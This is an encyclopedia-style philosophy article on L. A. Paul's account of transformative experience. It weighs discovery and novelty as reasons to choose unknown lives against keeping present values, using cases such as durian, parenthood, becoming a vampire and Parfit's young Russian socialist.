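# Discovery and novelty as reasons to accept unknown outcomes, and their conflict with present values

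## What is at stake in choosing an unknown experience

People sometimes choose an experience because they want to find out what it is like. They may not know whether it will be good, or even what they will care about afterwards. Philosophers, decision theorists and psychologists ask whether wanting to find out is a good reason to go ahead, and how much it can count when the result may be something the person now condemns. Much of the philosophical discussion uses a minor example, eating an unfamiliar fruit, and a major one, having a first child.

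### Two choices

The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work set off the recent debate, gave an example in a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014). A traveller in Thailand has to choose between ripe pineapple and ripe durian for breakfast. Durian is a Southeast Asian fruit that some people call the king of fruits and others find repulsive. She has eaten pineapple and likes it, but she has never eaten durian. She cannot learn its taste from the descriptions people have offered her, such as vanilla ice cream beside a sewer. Even chefs disagree about the fruit, so having a good palate would not help her predict whether she will like it. She cannot choose the taste she prefers because she does not yet have a preference between the two.

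*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) presents the second case. A woman without children is in a position, personally, physically and financially, to have one. She talks it over with her partner, pictures life with a child and life without, and picks the one that looks better to her. Paul argues that this way of deciding, which most people would call responsible, fails for the same reason as in the breakfast-table case: she has no way of knowing what one of the options is like. A large part of being a parent is the attachment to one particular child, who does not exist yet.

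The cases differ in the consequences of a mistake. A traveller who dislikes durian can push the plate away. Parenthood is an irreversible choice, meaning one after which a person cannot return to their earlier situation or recover their earlier values. Either loss can happen without the other. An emigrant can fly home after a year, but Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, points out that some experiences have effects that nobody can undo, even when the action is easy to reverse.

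Choosing an unknown experience can also affect other people. In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2019) describes the choice of whether to eat durian for breakfast as one made in a safe environment, with no moral value at risk and no threat to the eater's long-term good. Having a child can end a parent's career. It also creates someone with a life of their own, and possibly a line of descendants who will add to carbon emissions.

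### How decision theory represents such choices

Decision theory describes a rational chooser using two sets of numbers, credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A utility measures how much the chooser values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

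Suppose the menu also lists mango, which the traveller knows well. She gives a ripe mango a utility of 10 and an unripe one 2. The pineapple is always ripe, and she gives it 7. If her credence that the mango is ripe is 0.75, its expected utility is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and she should order it. If her credence drops to 0.5, the mango's expected utility falls to 6, and she should order the pineapple.

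For durian she can write the same kind of sum, with "I like it" and "I don't" as the two outcomes. Paul objects that she has no numbers to put in place of the 10 and 2. In the parenthood paper, Paul makes the point with Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread. Labelling one outcome "delicious" and another "disgusting" does not give either a utility, because the eater would also have to know how intense the deliciousness or disgust is, and she can learn that only by tasting. More cautious rules don't help either. Maximin, for example, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but to apply it she still needs to know how bad the worst outcome is.

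The missing quantity is what Paul calls subjective value, the value an outcome has because of what it is like to live it. It covers more than pleasure and pain. A parent may find her exhaustion at three in the morning unpleasant and still value what it is like to live her life.

Bykvist connects the problem with a wider gap in the standard theory. In that theory, a chooser may be unsure whether it will rain, but she knows that it might, what follows if she leaves her umbrella at home, and how much she minds getting wet. Economists have begun to study awareness growth, in which a person conceives of possibilities she could not previously describe. The durian eater is a mild example, since she can name the outcome but cannot imagine it. Bykvist thinks she can still choose rationally as long as her evidence supports some credences about how much she will like the fruit, whatever it tastes like.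 The disagreement is partly about whether she needs to know only how she will respond to the taste or also what the taste is like.

### What makes an experience transformative

In Paul's strict sense, a transformative experience both teaches a person something she could not have learned without it (epistemic transformation) and changes her core preferences (personal transformation).

Paul models the first condition on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson was arguing about the nature of the mind, but Paul needs only the point that some things can't be learned without experience. Tasting durian for the first time meets this condition but usually not the second,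 because it rarely changes anyone's core preferences.

Parenthood does both for most people. It also raises a difficulty that the durian case lacks, because it changes the preferences the chooser was using to decide. In her 2014 talk, Paul imagines someone who thinks of herself as thoroughly child-free. All the research indicates, and all her friends agree, that if she had a child, she would rate being a parent far above the life she has now. She gives parenthood a low utility now but would give it a very high one after having a child. The rule of maximizing expected utility does not by itself determine which of these utilities she should use.

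Paul's purest case is an invented one from *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, in which a person gets a single chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all accepted already, and they love it. They cannot explain what it is like to someone who is still human, and their enthusiasm reflects the preferences they now have as vampires.

Whether an experience is transformative depends on the person. The philosopher Felipe Pereira, in *Transformative Experiences*, stresses that no candidate is sure to transform everyone who goes through it. In an exchange with Paul described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argued that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that someone with enough of this experience may already have been transformed.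 The reply is consistent, but it makes it hard to estimate how many real cases there are. Parenthood might be transformative for an only child and much less so for the eldest of seven.

### Reasons for trying the unknown

"I want to find out" can stand for several different reasons, and they do not apply in the same circumstances.

One reason to choose an unknown experience is that finding out what it is like improves later choices. A traveller with a month of Thai breakfasts ahead of her can try durian once, then order it every morning if she likes it and never again if she does not. She risks one bad breakfast for the chance of weeks of good ones. This benefit is called information value, and decision theorists have a standard way of calculating it. It depends on having later choices to improve, so it falls to nearly nothing on the last morning of the trip if she will never see the fruit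 again. Having a first child has some information value, since the parents may go on to decide about a second, but they cannot use what they learn to revise the decision to have the first.

A person who has never eaten durian may want to know how it tastes. Discovery value is the worth she places on finding out what something is like, whether it proves good or bad. Paul calls this revelatory value, and she proposes that people facing a transformative experience should decide by asking whether they want the revelation. Bykvist grants that someone may simply want to collect tastes, pleasant and unpleasant alike. He distinguishes this from tasting something for another end, such as gaining a reputation as a daredevil. Discovery value is also distinct from enjoyment, since a person can expect durian to be horrible and want to taste it anyway. Larger choices offer more to discover, because the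 person learns both what the new life is like and who she becomes in living it. Paul thinks that even hardship can have value of this kind. Discovery value can also be zero or negative, since some people would rather not know.

Formal models of exploration often include an exploration bonus, an amount added to an option's value because the option is unfamiliar or informative. The bonus can represent either information value or discovery value, so readers cannot always tell from the model which one is meant.

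Someone may also try the unknown because it could give her better values than she has now. Pereira's example is a student who signs up for a music appreciation class. She already cares a little about classical music, or she would not have enrolled, but she does not yet grasp what is good about it, and the point of the class is to help her do so. Agnes Callard, the philosopher who developed this account, calls the process aspiration. Unlike the other two reasons, aspiration depends on the claim that the new values will be an improvement. Someone who tries durian to collect a new taste, for example, need not believe that it will improve her values.

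Liking the result afterwards does not show that the change was an improvement. Paul (2019) observes in *Reply to Symposiasts* that if becoming a vampire is what makes people approve of being vampires, their approval gives no independent check on whether the change was right for the person they used to be.

A person can have any one of these reasons without the others. The music student may have no taste for novelty. Someone may want to know what combat is like while expecting it to make him a worse man and to teach him nothing he will use. Many people try new dishes only until they find one they can rely on.

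### What preserving present values can mean

Discovery can conflict with a person's present commitments, which are the values, projects and obligations she holds when choosing. The claim that a choice should preserve these commitments is ambiguous.

It may mean avoiding outcomes that her values condemn. A pacifist who becomes a traditional vampire will kill people, and those killings are wrong by her present standards, however much she comes to enjoy them. The concern here is with what happens in the world, including her own actions.

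A person's existing projects and obligations, such as a half-finished book, a thriving career or a promise to look after an elderly father, can give her reason to hold back from a new life, even if she condemns nothing in it. Paul notes that such commitments often make parenthood a hard choice, especially for women, who are likely to lose earnings and advancement by having children.

Protecting one's present values may also mean keeping them from changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian aristocrat, a socialist who stands to inherit a fortune. He suspects that he will lose his convictions once he is rich, and he asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens.

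Few people want to protect every preference in this way. Bykvist, using an idea of Parfit's, says that he loves fermented cabbage and wants to eat it in future if he still likes it then. This preference is conditional, meaning that it matters to him only while he has it. But he wants to be honest in future even if he stops caring about honesty. A preference that is meant to hold even if the person later loses it is an ideal. People who lose a conditional preference have lost nothing by their own standards, so the demand to keep one's values from changing is strongest for ideals.

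A person can act on one of these demands without acting on the others. Suppose the young Russian could irrevocably sign away his inheritance in advance. He would secure the outcome that his socialism calls for, even if he later lost his convictions. An activist might do the reverse and turn down a government post because power would weaken her beliefs, although she knows that someone worse will take the job. She keeps her values, but the outcome is bad by their standard. A man may look forward to the way fatherhood will change him and still put it off for two years to meet an obligation, because he has promised to nurse his father.

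Which conflict arises depends on both the reason and the commitment. Someone who wants better values cannot insist on keeping her current ones, at least in the part of her life she hopes to improve. Information value rarely raises that problem in small matters like breakfast. Discovery value conflicts with fixed values only when the experience transforms the person as well as teaching her. Whether or not it does, discovery value can conflict with the other two demands, as it would for a strict vegetarian who is curious about the taste of veal.

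### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Paul says in her 2014 talk that she is discussing normative decision theory, which concerns how people should choose, rather than behavioural decision theory, which concerns how they do choose. The evidence can be divided in roughly the same way.

Philosophers use arguments to test whether a reason is a good one, usually by imagining a case in which only that reason remains. In the случай of the durian on the last morning, for example, there are no later choices to consider, so any remaining pull must have another source. Formal models are useful for working out what follows from a reason once someone has accepted it. If a person gives discovery a utility of 3, a model can show which risks she should take for it and when she should stop exploring, but not whether 3 was the right number.

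Laboratory experiments can show whether people pay for knowledge they cannot use, and how they judge options unlike anything they have tried. Field studies and surveys follow people through real changes and record how they rate their lives afterwards. These results provide direct evidence for or against the factual premises in the arguments, such as the premise that nobody can predict how parenthood will suit them. They cannot show that curiosity is a good reason to choose an unknown experience, even if they show that it is common.

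Survey results are also hard to apply to a single person's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose that half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who has not decided about the epidural does not know which figure applies to her. With an experience she has never had, there may be other such differences that nobody has thought to ask about.

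## Philosophical arguments for choosing in order to discover

L. A. Paul argues that the usual way of choosing fails, and concludes by advising people to ask whether they want the discovery. Few philosophers have accepted this advice. The objections vary in strength, and most still allow discovery some part in a good decision. John Stuart Mill and several recent writers have defended new experience, or the freedom to seek it, on other grounds.

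### The vampire's offer

Paul designed the vampire case to remove most of the ordinary grounds for a decision. In *Becoming a Vampire*, one painless bite permanently turns a person into a vampire. The person choosing will gain new senses, great strength and immortality, but she will have to drink blood and avoid the sun. Modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, so she need not kill anyone. Her friends who have already accepted had interests and lives like hers, so she cannot attribute their enthusiasm to odd tastes they already had. She is left to decide based on what life as a vampire would be like for her, which she cannot know.

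Paul's argument has six steps:

1. A rational choice maximizes expected utility, so a person needs a value for every possible outcome.
2. When she is choosing a future life for herself, subjective value makes up part of each outcome's value, and it may be large enough to settle the matter.
3. She can assess the subjective value of a life only by imagining what it would be like to live it.
4. She can imagine this accurately only if she has had an experience of that kind.
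5. She has never had an experience of the kind that a vampire has.
6. She therefore cannot give a value to life as a vampire, and cannot choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like.

Paul (2015), in *Transformative Choice*, restates this conditional conclusion for parenthood: someone who does not know what being a parent is like cannot rationally decide whether to become one, at least if she decides on the basis of what she thinks it would be like. On the Oxford University Press blog, Paul also points out that a person who refuses to become a vampire because of what she thinks it would be like is no more rational than one who accepts for that reason.

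The philosopher Daniel Villiger's overview *Transformative Experience* (2024), which shares its title with Paul's book, shows how much her argument depends on a particular view of decision theory. Paul treats utilities as real states of mind that a person can consult while deciding. Many economists treat them only as a summary of what a person chooses. On their view, someone who decides to have a child is rational as long as her preferences are consistent with one another, and she has no utilities in her mind to consult. Other theorists judge the choice and ignore the reasoning behind it. For them, a woman who resolves to try for a baby if it rains on her next birthday would be choosing rationally if the choice maximizes her expected utility. Neither view would help the person with the vampire's offer decide whether to accept it.

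Paul treats subjective value as central partly because people in affluent Western cultures commonly approach large personal decisions by asking what each future would be like for them. She also argues that the unknown subjective value of a life could be high or low enough to outweigh everything the person can assess in advance.

Bykvist denies that a person has to imagine a life to assess its subjective value. If that value depends on her response, such as whether she would like a vampire's life for how it feels, then evidence about how much she would like it is enough. He thinks the same is true of eating durian.

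Paul sometimes writes as if the character of an experience adds value in its own right, as when she suggests that the intensity of durian's taste affects how good or bad it is to eat. Bykvist replies that even wine experts do not give the highest marks to the wine with the most intense acidity, sweetness and tannins. He imagines someone whose crystal ball shows exactly how happy and wealthy parenthood would make him, how it would affect his career and how happy the child would be. Bykvist argues that only a "texture fetishist" would complain that he still could not assess the outcome without knowing precisely how it would feel.

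Paul answers that caring how a life would feel is not a fetish when choosing it means giving up another life. She adds that, given human psychology, nobody can know how she will respond to such a life before experiencing it. A mother who puts aside an important work project to play with her baby is responding to an attachment that did not exist when she was deciding whether to have a child. The argument therefore depends on the claim that testimony and past experience are too weak a guide to how a person will respond. This claim cannot hold for every new experience, since people know that being eaten by a shark would be terrible without going through it. Whether it holds for parenthood or emigration depends on how well people can predict their own reactions.

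### Asking about the discovery instead

Paul proposes describing the outcomes differently. The person asks whether she wants to discover what it is like to be a vampire, rather than trying to assess what it is like. Since the value of discovery does not depend on how life as a vampire turns out, she can compare it with the value of the human life she already knows. A recruit would likewise ask whether he wants to discover what it is like to be a soldier.

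A transformed person may lose the taste for discovery that led her to accept the unknown outcome. *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest* (Ulusoy, 2018) explains that Paul addresses this problem by requiring the person to want to find out who she will become as well as what the life is like. She therefore needs a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have. She must favour exchanging her present preferences for others that she cannot yet describe.

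A person can also decline for reasons of the same kind. In her reply to critics, Paul says that someone may prefer to stay as she is even if the experts are right that she would be happier as a vampire. On this view, people who do not want children are not necessarily failing to see what is good for them. Paul considers either decision rational and authentic as long as the person understands that she is choosing what kind of self to be.

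### Can discovery settle the matter?

Suppose the person values her human life at 7. She can assess some features of a vampire's life in advance, such as having time to write every book she has planned, and she values these at 2. She values discovering what the life is like at 3. If u is the unknown subjective value of living it, accepting is worth 5 + u. She should accept if u is greater than 2, but she has no idea whether it is.

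Paul argues that the features worth 2 cannot settle the decision because u, the unknown subjective value, could be large enough to outweigh them. Critics ask why u could not also outweigh the discovery, worth 3, and according to Villiger nobody has yet given a reason. Villiger himself defends the claim that unknown subjective value can always outweigh the values a person can assess. Anyone who accepts this claim has the most trouble explaining why discovery value would be an exception.

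Discovery value is guaranteed, because the person learns what the life is like whether it is good or bad, but so is having time for her books, so the guarantee doesn't set discovery apart. A better reply is that if she has no evidence at all about u, she has no more reason to expect a good life than a bad one, and she might leave u out and decide on what she can assess. That policy is reasonable, but it gives discovery no special standing, because she must count the books too. With these numbers she should refuse, since accepting is worth 5 without u and her human life is worth 7. If she found her human life dull and gave it only 4, she should accept.

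In this example, living as a vampire would have to be worth more than 5 to justify accepting without discovery value, but only more than 2 with it. How much difference discovery makes in real decisions depends on how large its value is relative to the other values. In *What's So Great About Experience?*, the philosopher Kauppinen thinks that it is small in major decisions. He grants that if a man has a child and finds that he hates being a parent, learning this about himself may be good for him. But the knowledge is worth far less than what he loses by being a parent who hates it. Kauppinen also reports that Paul told him in correspondence that she does not fully endorse the claim that discovery value is enough to justify a major decision. If so, they may disagree mainly about how much discovery counts.

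### Knowing what a discovery is worth

To compare the discovery with her human life, the person has to know how much the discovery is worth to her. Paul's argument creates a problem for her own proposal here. If the discovery is valuable because of how it feels to make it, its value is subjective, and the person cannot know how it feels to discover what a vampire's life is like until she has done it. If it is valuable for some other reason, such as widening her range of experience, she can assess that value in advance, but Paul has argued that such values cannot settle the choice by themselves.

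Bykvist doubts that all discoveries feel much alike, a claim Paul could use to defend the idea that people know in advance how a discovery will feel. For him, learning what Vegemite tastes like felt quite unlike learning what it is like to be a parent. Paul also holds that what an experience is like can depend on what it is about, so it is hard for her to claim that discoveries of such different things feel the same.

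She could say instead that discoveries are alike in the respects that matter, so a person can extrapolate from the ones she has already made. But then she could also extrapolate to the life itself. Someone who has known sleepless nights, strong attachment and devotion to a vulnerable person could form a rough idea of how she would value parenthood, and would not need to ask about discovery.

Bykvist says Paul needs an argument that people can value discoveries in advance more easily than the lives they would discover. There is such an argument, at least for some people. A forty-year-old woman has made many discoveries, including some about things she turned out to hate, and she knows whether she tends to be glad she found out. She may have had no experience that resembles a vampire's life, so her past is better evidence about her taste for discovery than about that life. The evidence is still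 weak if all her earlier discoveries were minor, such as new foods and cities.

Most people who are curious about durian probably want to know how it tastes and do not care how it feels to have that knowledge. Bykvist says he does not care either, and he finds it implausible that rationality requires anyone to. If he is right, discovery value is not a kind of subjective value, and Paul has to let it count alongside morality, achievement and everything else a person can value without knowing how it feels.

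### Choosing between two unknown lives

Suppose a werewolf makes the same person a rival offer. She has never lived as a vampire or as a werewolf, and she would learn something extraordinary either way. Ulusoy argues that a general taste for discovery cannot distinguish between transformative experiences, so that taste alone gives her no basis for choosing. The same difficulty is common in ordinary life. A school leaver choosing between emigrating and joining the army faces a new experience either way, and a woman who decides at thirty-five not to have children will also grow old in a way that is new to her.

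Paul mentions such cases only briefly, saying that the person must choose to discover one kind of life over another. This answer is better than it may seem, because curiosity is usually about something in particular. A woman can long to know what it is like to raise a child but have no interest in what it is like to fight, so she can value the two discoveries differently.

However, her preference must have some basis. She has heard parents and soldiers describe their lives, and one description attracts her more. If she relies on these descriptions to decide which life to discover, she can hardly deny that they are also evidence about how good each life would be. Ulusoy considers letting people use outside information to judge how much a discovery is worth, and concludes that this would sometimes help people who don't know what a life is like, but would not help them decide whether to let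 their preferences change.

### Having a child in order to find out

"I wanted to know what it was like" is a good explanation for ordering durian. Bykvist thinks it would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed as an explanation for becoming a parent, a soldier or a vampire. The soldier may be fighting in an unjust war, and the parent has created a person with interests of her own. Kauppinen says more bluntly that no one should have a child to find out whether he loves or hates having one.

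Paul replies that she never meant to set moral values aside. She thinks they should play the same part in these decisions as in any other, but that they do not single out one option in the cases that interest her. She describes a man, blind from birth, who could have an operation to gain sight. He would be able to watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would lose some of the hearing and bodily awareness he relies on to get around, and sight acquired so late would not make up for that loss. He is not morally required to choose either life. If he has the operation to discover what seeing is like, it would be odd to call him frivolous.

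Unlike a parent, the blind man bears most of the consequences of his choice himself. Curiosity sounds frivolous when it is someone's only reason and another person has to live with the result. A couple who want to love and raise a child, and are ready for the work, can also be curious about what it will be like without seeming frivolous. Curiosity would not excuse someone who enlisted in an unjust war, however clearly he understood what he was choosing.

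The parents Paul describes are also seeking more than a new sensation. They are open to suffering as well as joy, and they are willing to rebuild their lives around the child. They sound much less self-absorbed because they are committed to the child, but they could have that commitment without being curious at all.

### Wanting to know, without recasting the choice

In Bykvist's view, discovery has value, and people do not need to redescribe their decisions to take that value into account. Discovering what something is like has value for a person if she wants to know, whether or not the knowledge feels like anything or the experience itself is good.

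A person who chooses in this way first works out whether she wants the knowledge for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as recommending durian to friends who share her tastes. If it is a means, she estimates how likely the knowledge is to bring about what she wants. She then asks ordinary questions about morality and prudence, such as whether it is all right to live like that. Finally, she weighs her wish to know against the answers.

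In the vampire case, the person choosing might badly want to know what a vampire's life is like. She would also consider whether it is acceptable to live on the blood of farm animals, what would happen to the relatives who depend on her, and how people like her have fared as vampires. Her curiosity might or might not decide the matter, but she does not have to treat the choice as only about discovery.

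Bykvist thinks that the chooser can get enough evidence about how she would fare. She can combine average results for people like her with what people she trusts tell her about how the change affected them and, more importantly, why. Paul is wary of this. In Paul's example, Sally has always believed that having a child would make her happy, but decides against it because research suggests that she would be better off childless. Paul calls the decision bizarre and says that Sally is giving up her autonomy for the sake of rationality. Bykvist sees nothing odd in it, because Sally wants to be happy and is using the best evidence about how to be happy. She would be giving up her autonomy if she instead had no view of her own and did whatever a social scientist told her. Other philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew, have built decision models in which testimony supplies the values that the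 chooser lacks.

This version of discovery value avoids most of the problems with Paul's. A person's wish to know can be as specific as she likes, and she does not have to predict how satisfying it will feel to know. Since the wish is only one consideration among several, it need not justify having a child by itself. However, discovery no longer offers a special way to decide when subjective value is unknown. If a person has poor evidence about how she would fare, her decision is still a gamble, and wanting to know gives her one more reason to take it.

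Bykvist also sets aside cases in which the experience changes the person's core preferences. Paul objects that he cannot do this for major decisions, because in those cases the new knowledge itself causes the change. The objection has some force. If becoming a vampire will change what a person considers prudent or right, she has to know whether to weigh her curiosity against her present standards or her later ones, and Bykvist's procedure gives her no way to decide.

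### Mill's experiments in living

On Bykvist's account, a person who is not curious has no reason of this kind to try anything new. Mill thought that new ways of living were valuable even to people with no appetite for them. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that there should be "different experiments of living", as long as they do not injure others, so that people can find out in practice what each is worth. He compares this with the case for free discussion, since people make mistakes about how to live just as they do about what is true. Customs are evidence of what earlier generations learned, but their experience may have been too narrow or they may have misread it, and even a sound custom may not suit a particular person.

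Much of the information value of such experiments goes to people other than the experimenter. If a commune collapses, its neighbours learn not to copy it. Mill expected few experiments to improve on established practice, and he wanted society to permit many of them for the sake of those few. His argument gives a society a strong reason to allow experiments, but it gives an individual a much weaker reason to make one, since she suffers most of the harm if it fails. This imbalance is greater when her choice is irreversible, because she cannot get her earlier life back, while her neighbours can still drop a bad practice. The argument also would not support a hermit who tried a new way of living and died before he could use or pass on what he had learned. And if an experiment changes the standards of the people who try it, as becoming a vampire may, their approval is poor evidence for anyone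 else.

Mill also holds that individuality is itself part of well-being. He writes that a man who lets others choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation, while a man who chooses for himself has to use observation, judgement and self-control. This argument supports choosing for oneself, whether the way of life chosen is old or new. A woman who considers the alternatives carefully and then takes over the family farm has used all the faculties Mill lists.

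Mill comes closest to valuing novelty itself when he says that in his age the mere refusal to follow custom is a service. Even there, he values the refusal because it weakens the tyranny of public opinion, so one more eccentric would do little good in a society that already admired them.

### Interesting lives

In *The Psychologically Rich Life* (2020), the philosopher Lorraine Besser and the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi argue that psychological richness is a further way, besides happiness and meaning, in which a life can be good for the person who lives it. They describe a psychologically rich life as complex, with many different interesting experiences and a wide range of deep emotions. They contrast it with a happy life, which can be comfortable and monotonous, and a meaningful life, which may consist of repetitive work for a good cause.

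The case for this view depends on separating interest from pleasure and purpose. A traveller may find an exhausting journey deeply interesting even though she does not enjoy it and it does nobody any good. If she is nevertheless better off than she would have been after a mildly pleasant week at home, then an account of the good life that mentions only happiness and meaning is incomplete. Surveys can measure how many people want a psychologically rich life, but it takes argument to establish whether they are right to want it.

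Kauppinen denies that richness or variety is good in itself. He holds that an experience, considered simply as an experience, is good for a person only to the extent that it contributes to her happiness. He imagines someone who follows a performance of *Macbeth* attentively but neither enjoys it nor gets anything further from it. Her experience is rich, but he cannot see how it benefits her. He adds that richness and complexity would not make torture any better, except that the victim might be less bored.

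The torture example is weaker than it seems, because pain is bad enough to hide any small value the variety might have. *Macbeth* is a fairer test. Besser and Oishi could say that being absorbed for three hours was worthwhile for a spectator, whether or not she enjoyed it. Kauppinen defines happiness broadly, to include moods and states such as being in the "flow" of an activity. If absorption also counts, the two sides agree that the evening was good for her and disagree mainly about what to call it.

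Kauppinen also addresses novelty in particular, arguing that people want it because repetition dulls pleasure. They enjoy the film *Groundhog Day* less each time they see it, for example, so they look for something new. He returns to Mary, who has just seen red for the first time, and asks whether it would be good for her to see a slightly different shade every day for the rest of her life. The experiences would all be new, but he doubts that she would enjoy them.

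This is a good argument against valuing novelty for itself, but it does not apply to the value of interest. Mary's thousandth shade would be new but uninteresting, and a pianist may find the same Bach prelude interesting for forty years. Besser and Oishi defend interest and variety, which new experiences often but not always bring. They also allow that novels, films and televised sport can make a life richer. A person who wants such a life therefore has a reason to escape monotony, but no particular reason to do something irreversible when books or a series of smaller ventures would be enough. A transformative choice can even make a life less varied, for instance when a new parent has no time for anything else for several years.

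### A right to find out for oneself

When someone is about to choose an unknown life, other people often have a say or want one. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, Akhlaghi asks when they may interfere. In one of his cases, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid job in the city to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen considers trying to stop him. Akhlaghi counts force, manipulation and even rational persuasion as interference.

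Akhlaghi rejects the view that Shireen may step in if teaching would be bad for Siavash, because she cannot know beforehand whether it would be, and because it is unclear whether his present or his future interests should count. She would face the same difficulties if she tried to calculate expected utility on his behalf. Yet Akhlaghi thinks some interference is plainly permissible, for example when a person wants to find out what it is like to go on a killing spree.

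Akhlaghi's solution is a moral right that he calls revelatory autonomy, the right to decide for oneself to discover how one's life will go, and who one will become, by making a transformative choice. Others have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs the right, as the wrongness of killing does in the case of the spree. He bases the right on the value of self-making. People who face a transformative choice cannot control who they become, but they can decide for themselves whether to find out, and he thinks this means they partly author their own lives.

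The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core preferences, so Shireen would need a much better reason to interfere with a decision to go to university than with a decision to try a first cheeseburger. She would also violate Siavash's right by arguing so early or so forcefully that he could not think the matter through, or by arguing as if she knew what teaching would be like for him.

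A published reply, *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, objects that Akhlaghi asserts this right with little argument, and that it covers both too much and too little. His wording of the duty shows part of the problem, because it protects people who choose to undergo a transformative experience. Badgering someone into having a child seems to be the same kind of wrong as badgering them out of it, but only the second interferes with a choice to be transformed.

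Even if the right exists, it does not give Siavash a reason to become a teacher, since people have a right to make many choices that they have no good reason to make. The right is also based on self-making, which does not require novelty. A man deciding whether to return to the monastery he left at thirty knows quite well what the life is like, yet his decision may shape him as deeply as Siavash's would. Having less to discover does not give his friends more right to interfere.

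## Philosophical arguments for keeping present values

A person can refuse an unknown life because she knows that something in it would be terrible, or because it might take away the values she lives by. Hardly anyone objects to refusing terrible outcomes, although L. A. Paul has had trouble fitting such refusals into her theory. Whether people should protect their values from change is much more controversial.

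### Pain that nobody needs to imagine

Paul holds that people cannot assess a radically new experience unless they have had one of the same kind. She makes an exception for being eaten alive by sharks, being hit by a bus, and having one's legs amputated without anaesthetic. People do not have to imagine these experiences accurately, because they know they would be bad whatever they were like. Paul thinks people should decide whether to become parents by asking whether they want the discovery, but they do not have to ask that here.

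The philosophers Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera argue that Paul has to give up either the rule or the exception. They imagine a series of possible outcomes that each last thirty days. The first contains one second of intense pain, and each later outcome adds one more second, so outcome 500,000 contains nearly six days of pain. The outcomes also differ in everything else. One might be a month of a parent's life and the next a month of an astronaut's, so someone who has lived one does not know what any other is like. Campbell and Mosquera think there are enough kinds of life to fill the series. They count more than three million just by combining a few professions, religions, disabilities and other categories.

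Suppose the chooser's present life is like outcome 1. The early outcomes resemble Paul's usual cases, in which a strange life includes a little pain, and the late ones resemble the shark attack. Somewhere in the series, Paul's rule must stop applying and her exception must start. Campbell and Mosquera put the change at outcome 500,001 for the sake of argument.

The discontinuity objection to Paul's rule is that the chooser's knowledge disappears too suddenly. She knows that outcome 500,001 is worse than her present life. Outcome 500,000 has one second less pain, yet under the rule she has no idea how it compares. But if she is sure that outcome 500,001 is bad because of its pain, she should be nearly as sure about outcome 500,000.

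The sensitivity objection is that the chooser can rank outcome 500,001 below outcome 500,000, although they differ by only one second of pain, but cannot rank outcome 500,000 below outcome 1, although they differ by 499,999 seconds. This is like seeing that a man of 1.51 metres is taller than a woman of 1.50 metres, but being unable to tell how his height compares with that of a woman of two metres.

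Paul might reply that the boundary between outcomes the chooser can assess and those she cannot is vague, like the boundary between short and tall people. Campbell and Mosquera answer that wherever anyone draws a sharper boundary, two outcomes that differ by one second will still fall on opposite sides of it. People can also compare two heights even though it is vague who counts as tall.

Considering discovery does not help if its value replaces pain in the assessment. The chooser would then have to decide about outcome 500,000 solely on whether she wanted to find out what it was like, without counting its six days of pain. For outcome 500,001, she could ignore discovery altogether, even though the two outcomes differ by only one second.

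The objections are much weaker if she weighs the value of discovery against the pain. Suppose each second of pain subtracts one unit of value for her, and discovering what a new life is like adds 100,000. Other things equal, she should choose the new life if it contains up to about 28 hours more pain than her present one, and refuse it if it contains more. One second can still change the decision, but only where the two options are almost equally good, and she counts both pain and discovery at every point in the series. Curiosity also gives her a reason to meet the sharks, but one far too weak to justify doing so.

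The chooser cannot leave everything else aside, because each outcome also contains a life whose subjective value she does not know. To be sure that the shark attack is worse whatever it is like, she has to assume some limit on how good the unknown part could be. If a similar limit applies to an outcome with slightly less pain, she can be nearly sure about that one too, and her confidence will fall gradually as the pain decreases. Weighing therefore removes the sudden jumps, but Paul would have to give up the claim that the chooser has no idea what the less painful outcomes are worth. Campbell and Mosquera would willingly drop that claim, since they find it far more plausible that anyone can know a shark attack is bad.

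Pain is a convenient example because the person who suffers it continues to hate it. But someone who becomes a traditional vampire may come to enjoy killings she condemned beforehand. When choosing whether to become one, she has to decide whether her later approval should affect her choice.

### Ideals that may fade

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a young Russian socialist who intends to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them, but fears that wealth will corrupt him. In case his ideals fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, telling her that if he ever asks for her consent, the man asking will be only his corrupted later self. In middle age he asks for her consent and says that he releases her from the promise.

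The person who receives a promise can ordinarily cancel it, except when something clouds his judgement, as with a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, but Parfit suggests that his wife can still consider herself bound, because she made the promise to a younger self who in a sense no longer exists. In Parfit's view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. When these have weakened enough, people can naturally speak of a new self, just as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor periods.

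Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the story breaks one of Parfit's own principles, that a person can bind only himself by a promise. If the middle-aged Russian is a different self, the young one had no right to sign away what that other self would inherit. The wife has also aged about twenty years, so if her husband has become a new self, she may have too, in which case she never made the promise. Beck adds that she may even be a widow, and marriage vows lapse when a spouse dies.

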